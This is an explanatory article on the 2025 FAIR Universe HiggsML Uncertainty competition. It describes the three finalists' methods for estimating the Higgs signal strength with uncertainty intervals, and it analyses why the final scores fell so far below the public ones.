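Three entries led the public leaderboard by a wide margin when the competition closed in March 2025. The organisers then ran the teams' programs again on newly simulated events, giving every program the same 1,000 trials of 100 pseudo-experiments. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues (2025), in *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition*, report how the three did:

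| Team | Average coverage | Average width | Final score | Public score | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPHY | 0.6683 | 0.4599 | −0.582 | 0.878 | 200 CPU core hours |
| IBRAHIME | 0.6698 | 0.4974 | −0.576 | 0.823 | 10 GPU hours |
| HZUME | 0.6659 | 0.8134 | −2.165 | 0.179 | 1 CPU core hour |

HEPHY is a team of eight from the Institute of High Energy Physics in Vienna. IBRAHIME is Ibrahim Elsharkawy of the University of Illinois, and HZUME is Yota Hashizume of Kyoto University. All three programs estimate at least some of the biases from the pseudo-experiment itself, but by very different methods.

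### HEPHY: a likelihood without bins

The organisers' baseline sorts events into bins, which loses information because two events with the same score can respond differently to a bias, and a bin records only their total. *Unbinned inclusive cross-section measurements with machine-learned systematic uncertainties* (Benato, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) describes how HEPHY kept events separate where binning would have lost important information.

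The program first divides the events into six regions. The most valuable one requires two energetic jets and a low transverse mass, and contains about 226 Higgs events among 57,000 background events. The program analyses this region and two others event by event. It only counts the events in the remaining three, which help determine the background rates. One of these three holds most of the data, but the team found that analysing its events individually did not improve the measurement of μ, so the program analyses only about a tenth of all events that way.

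In each of the three detailed regions, a neural network estimates the probability that an event came from a Higgs boson, a Z boson, a pair of top quarks or a pair of other bosons. The team trained it on undistorted events and then calibrated it, so that among events it gives a 1% Higgs probability, about 1% are Higgs events. The calibration changes the Z probabilities by at most 2%, but there are so many Z events that skipping it shifts the estimate of μ by 0.3 to 0.4.

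A second set of networks learns the effects of the tau-scale, jet-scale and missing-energy biases. The team used the organisers' script to produce distorted copies of the simulation and trained the networks to compare them with the original. For any event, a network can then predict how much more or less common such events become when, for example, the tau scale is 1% too high. The three background-rate biases need no network because they only multiply the number of events by a known factor.

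These pieces give a formula for how common events like $x$ should be, relative to a simulation with μ = 1 and no biases:

$$R(x) = \mu\, g_H S_H + \sum_{p} k_p\, g_p S_p$$

The sum runs over the three backgrounds. Each $g$ is a calibrated probability from the first network, each $S$ is the change predicted by the second set, and each $k_p$ is the factor for a background rate. If an event has a 2% chance of being a Higgs event and there are no biases, doubling μ from 1 to 2 raises $R$ from 1 to 1.02. For an event with a 0.1% chance, $R$ rises only to 1.001. The measurement comes from adding up tens of thousands of these small differences:

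$$\ln L = \sum_i \ln R(x_i) - (N - N_0) - \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \nu_j^2$$

$N$ is the number of events expected for a given μ and set of biases, and $N_0$ is the number expected for μ = 1 without biases. Each $\nu_j$ is expressed in standard deviations, and the last term makes large biases less plausible. The three regions where events are only counted contribute similar terms.

For every candidate value of μ, the program adjusts all six nuisance parameters to maximize $\ln L$. The interval contains every μ for which this maximum is within 0.5 of the overall maximum. By a standard theorem, intervals built this way have the correct coverage when the dataset is large.

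On an idealised dataset with μ = 1, no biases and no random variation, the method gives an interval of ±0.17. A binned analysis with the same classifier gives ±0.21, and finer bins made little difference. Most of the improvement seems to come from estimating the biases better. The jet scale's contribution to the uncertainty on μ fell from 11.5% to 4%, and the tau scale's fell from 8.3% to 5.2%.

The fit could not fully separate the tau scale from the total background rate, because raising either one adds events.

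### IBRAHIME: features that resist the biases

Elsharkawy's program drops events without jets, because he found that they made the estimates worse, and handles events with one jet and events with two jets separately. It relies mainly on a *normalising flow*, a neural network that learns how common each kind of event is by reshaping a simple bell curve until it matches the data.

An ordinary flow trained on Higgs events also assigns a high density to Z events that look like them. Elsharkawy and Kahn (2025), in *Contrastive Normalizing Flows for Uncertainty-Aware Parameter Estimation*, therefore train each flow to give a high density to one class and a low density to the other. If $p_s$ and $p_b$ are the signal and background densities, the ideal result for a signal flow is proportional to

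$$\max(p_s - c\,p_b,\ 0)$$

where $c$ sets how strongly to avoid background. With $c = 2$, the flow's density is zero wherever the signal density is less than twice the background density. With $c = 0.5$ it covers more of the signal. The program uses both values, for signal and background flows and for both jet categories, which makes eight flows in all.

A flow's output may change less than a classifier's when the data shift. A classifier's boundary can run through regions with few events, so a small distortion may move an event across it. A background event deep in a region where the signal flow's density is zero will usually stay there. On artificial data with ten features, Elsharkawy and Kahn found that a classifier that also received the flow outputs was more accurate than a plain classifier for large distortions but less accurate for small ones.

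For the competition, Elsharkawy trained the flows on undistorted events and added their outputs to the 28 original features. He then trained a classifier on 1,000 datasets with different biases. To analyse a pseudo-experiment, the program makes a histogram of the classifier's scores and compares it with simulated histograms for many combinations of tau scale and jet scale. It fits μ and both scales together and reports the μ that gives the best match. The fit leaves out the other four biases, which Elsharkawy had found to matter less.

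The interval comes from a *Neyman construction*. Before seeing any test data, Elsharkawy simulated many pseudo-experiments for each of a range of true values of μ, drawing all six biases at random to account for them. The band recorded for each value held the central 68.27% of its estimates. Given a new estimate, the program reports every μ whose band contains it.

For example, if the estimates tend to be too high, the band for each μ might run from 0.2 below it to 0.3 above it. An estimate of 1.5 then gives an interval from 1.2 to 1.7, because it lies in the band of every μ in that range. The interval contains the true μ exactly when the estimate falls in the true μ's band, and the bands are built so that this happens 68.27% of the time. The method thus corrects for the high estimates, and its coverage is right at every μ as long as the simulation contains the right biases in the right proportions.

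It is less clear how much the flows helped. Elsharkawy and Kahn compare their method with a classifier that was also trained on biased data but had no flow features. Its intervals were 1.34 wide with only 43% coverage, but its fit also ignored the tau and jet scales, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the flows. A third version, which gave the biases directly to the classifier, had sound coverage but intervals 1.0 wide, more than twice the full method's 0.44 in the same test.

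### HZUME: summary statistics and decision trees

Hashizume's program reduces each pseudo-experiment to a short list of numbers. A decision tree gives every event a probability of being signal, and the program records the mean, spread and shape of the million probabilities. A second tree estimates biases such as the tau scale from the mean and variance of each feature.

Two models turn this list into an interval. The first divides the range from 0.1 to 3 into five equal bins, estimates the probability that μ is in each, and finds the narrowest interval that holds 68% of the probability. The second predicts the two ends of the interval directly. Hashizume found the second less accurate near 0.1 and 3, so the program uses the first model there and the second in between. The resulting intervals were 77% wider than HEPHY's, but training took one core hour instead of 200.

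### Why the final scores were so low

HEPHY's average width of 0.4599 would earn a score of $-\ln(0.4599 + 0.01) = 0.755$ without any penalty. Its final score was −0.582, so penalties lowered it by about 1.34. Its average coverage was 66.8%, well inside the penalty-free band of about 59% to 78%, so the penalties must have come from individual trials whose coverage was outside the band.

This problem did not show in the public scores. According to FAIR Universe's *Evaluation* page, the public score was based on "total coverage and average interval", so it pooled the 1,000 pseudo-experiments from all ten values of μ. A program could avoid a penalty even if its intervals contained the true value too rarely at one μ, as long as they contained it too often at another. The final score appears to be an average over trials, since FAIR Universe labels it the average quantile score, in which case errors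 in opposite directions no longer cancel.

Elsharkawy and Kahn's figures confirm that the score pools all 1,000 pseudo-experiments. The version with 43% coverage scored −11.152, which the formula reproduces only if it treats them as one batch. Elsharkawy and Kahn also report a width of 0.438, a coverage of 0.672 and a score of 0.823, which matches IBRAHIME's public score. The formula gives 0.823 with no penalty if the added constant is 0.001, the default in FAIR Universe's *Score module*, rather than the published 0.01.

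Pooling explains why the penalties did not appear in the public scores, but not why the final penalties were so large. Under the published rule, chance alone does not explain their size. A program with 66.8% coverage at every μ would occasionally have an unlucky trial, but this would lower its score by only about 0.01 on average.

The winners' coverage may really have been wrong at many values of μ. That would be surprising for HEPHY, which found the right coverage throughout the range in its own test on 50,000 pseudo-experiments, and for IBRAHIME, because the Neyman construction is designed to prevent such errors.

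Final scoring that was stricter than the published rule would explain the scores better. Measured coverage has a standard error of 0.015 over 1,000 pseudo-experiments and 0.047 over 100. If the scoring program applied the tolerance meant for 1,000 to trials of 100, even a sound method would often be penalized by chance. Under that rule, a method with 66.8% coverage at every μ and HEPHY's interval width would score about −0.57, close to HEPHY's actual −0.582. The same calculation gives −0.61 for IBRAHIME, which scored −0.576. Chance could move either team's score by about 0.06.

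The *Evaluation* page had announced sets of 1,000 pseudo-experiments for the final phase, so a leftover setting is plausible, though this is an inference from the arithmetic. Benato, Bhimji and colleagues list both sets of scores but do not explain the drop.

HZUME's result does point to wrong coverage. The stricter tolerance would put its score at about −1.2, roughly one point above the −2.165 it received. A likely reason is that its models learned to produce intervals that contained the true μ 68% of the time on average over the whole range, which does not guarantee 68% at any particular value.

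### The tie

IBRAHIME finished 0.006 ahead of HEPHY. HEPHY's narrower intervals gave it an advantage of about 0.08 in the score, but its larger penalties slightly outweighed this. To check whether the ranking was reliable, the organisers used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the existing results and recalculates the scores to see how much they vary. The scores varied too much to separate the two, so the organisers declared a tie and gave each winner $2,000. Hashizume received $500.

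### Intervals cut off at 3

Entrants knew that μ was never above 3, and the finalists' intervals stop there. This cutoff narrows any interval that would otherwise extend past 3, and it can never exclude the true value. In one of HEPHY's own tests, which did not use the cutoff, the true μ was 3 and the method gave 3.24 ± 0.25, an interval from 2.99 to 3.49. With the cutoff, the interval would have been 0.01 wide and would still have contained the true value.

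Benato, Bhimji and colleagues call this the only competition-specific "hack" they could identify. It would make no sense in a real measurement, where nobody knows the largest possible μ and a value above 3 would be a major discovery. The effect on the average is modest: if intervals near the limit would otherwise be about plus or minus 0.25, the cutoff takes roughly 0.02 off an average width of 0.46. But it reverses the trend at the top of the range, where the finalists' intervals get narrower, while in HEPHY's own tests the intervals get slightly wider as μ increases.

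### Room for improvement

The organisers also found that the two winners' results were only weakly correlated, so they concluded that neither entry had reached the optimum. This reasoning is sound if "results" means the estimates of μ, because two unbiased methods that both extracted all the information in a pseudo-experiment would make nearly the same error on it. If their errors differ, averaging the two estimates cancels part of the error. For example, if the methods were equally precise and had a correlation of 0.5, the average would have an error 13% smaller than either method alone. Chakkappai and colleagues therefore suggest combining the two models.

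The organisers do not give the correlation, so the possible gain is hard to estimate. But both winners leave information unused, since HEPHY merely counts most of the events and IBRAHIME discards events without jets.

### Later work, and the LHC experiments

A binned analysis of the dataset from September 2025 reached a coverage of 0.6697 with intervals 0.6342 wide. It used a different test protocol, so this width is not directly comparable with those of the finalists.

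The LHC experiments were already developing related methods. In December 2024, ATLAS published an unbinned analysis method that uses classifiers to model systematic uncertainties. In February 2025, CMS described a way to account for these uncertainties when training neural networks for binned analyses. Both papers appeared before the competition closed, so they did not result from it. Benato, Giordano and colleagues regard their approach as more flexible than ATLAS's because it can also represent biases whose effects depend on one another.

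HEPHY's method would have to handle far more biases in a real analysis than in the challenge. The team designed it so that physicists can add a new bias or background without retraining everything else. They expect its advantage over binning to grow with the number of biases, but have not yet shown that it does. *Defining a Minimum Resolution for Unbinned Analyses* (2026), part of the wider literature on unbinned measurements, cites the method.

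The organisers have kept a further 120 million simulated events private to check whether future methods have been tuned too closely to the public data. They have also used the format outside particle physics. *Fair Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Challenge*, a set of slides for a 2025 European physics conference, announces a NeurIPS 2025 competition on weak lensing, the slight distortion of galaxy images by the gravity of matter in front of them. Entrants had to estimate how much matter the universe contains and how strongly it clumps together, again with uncertainties.
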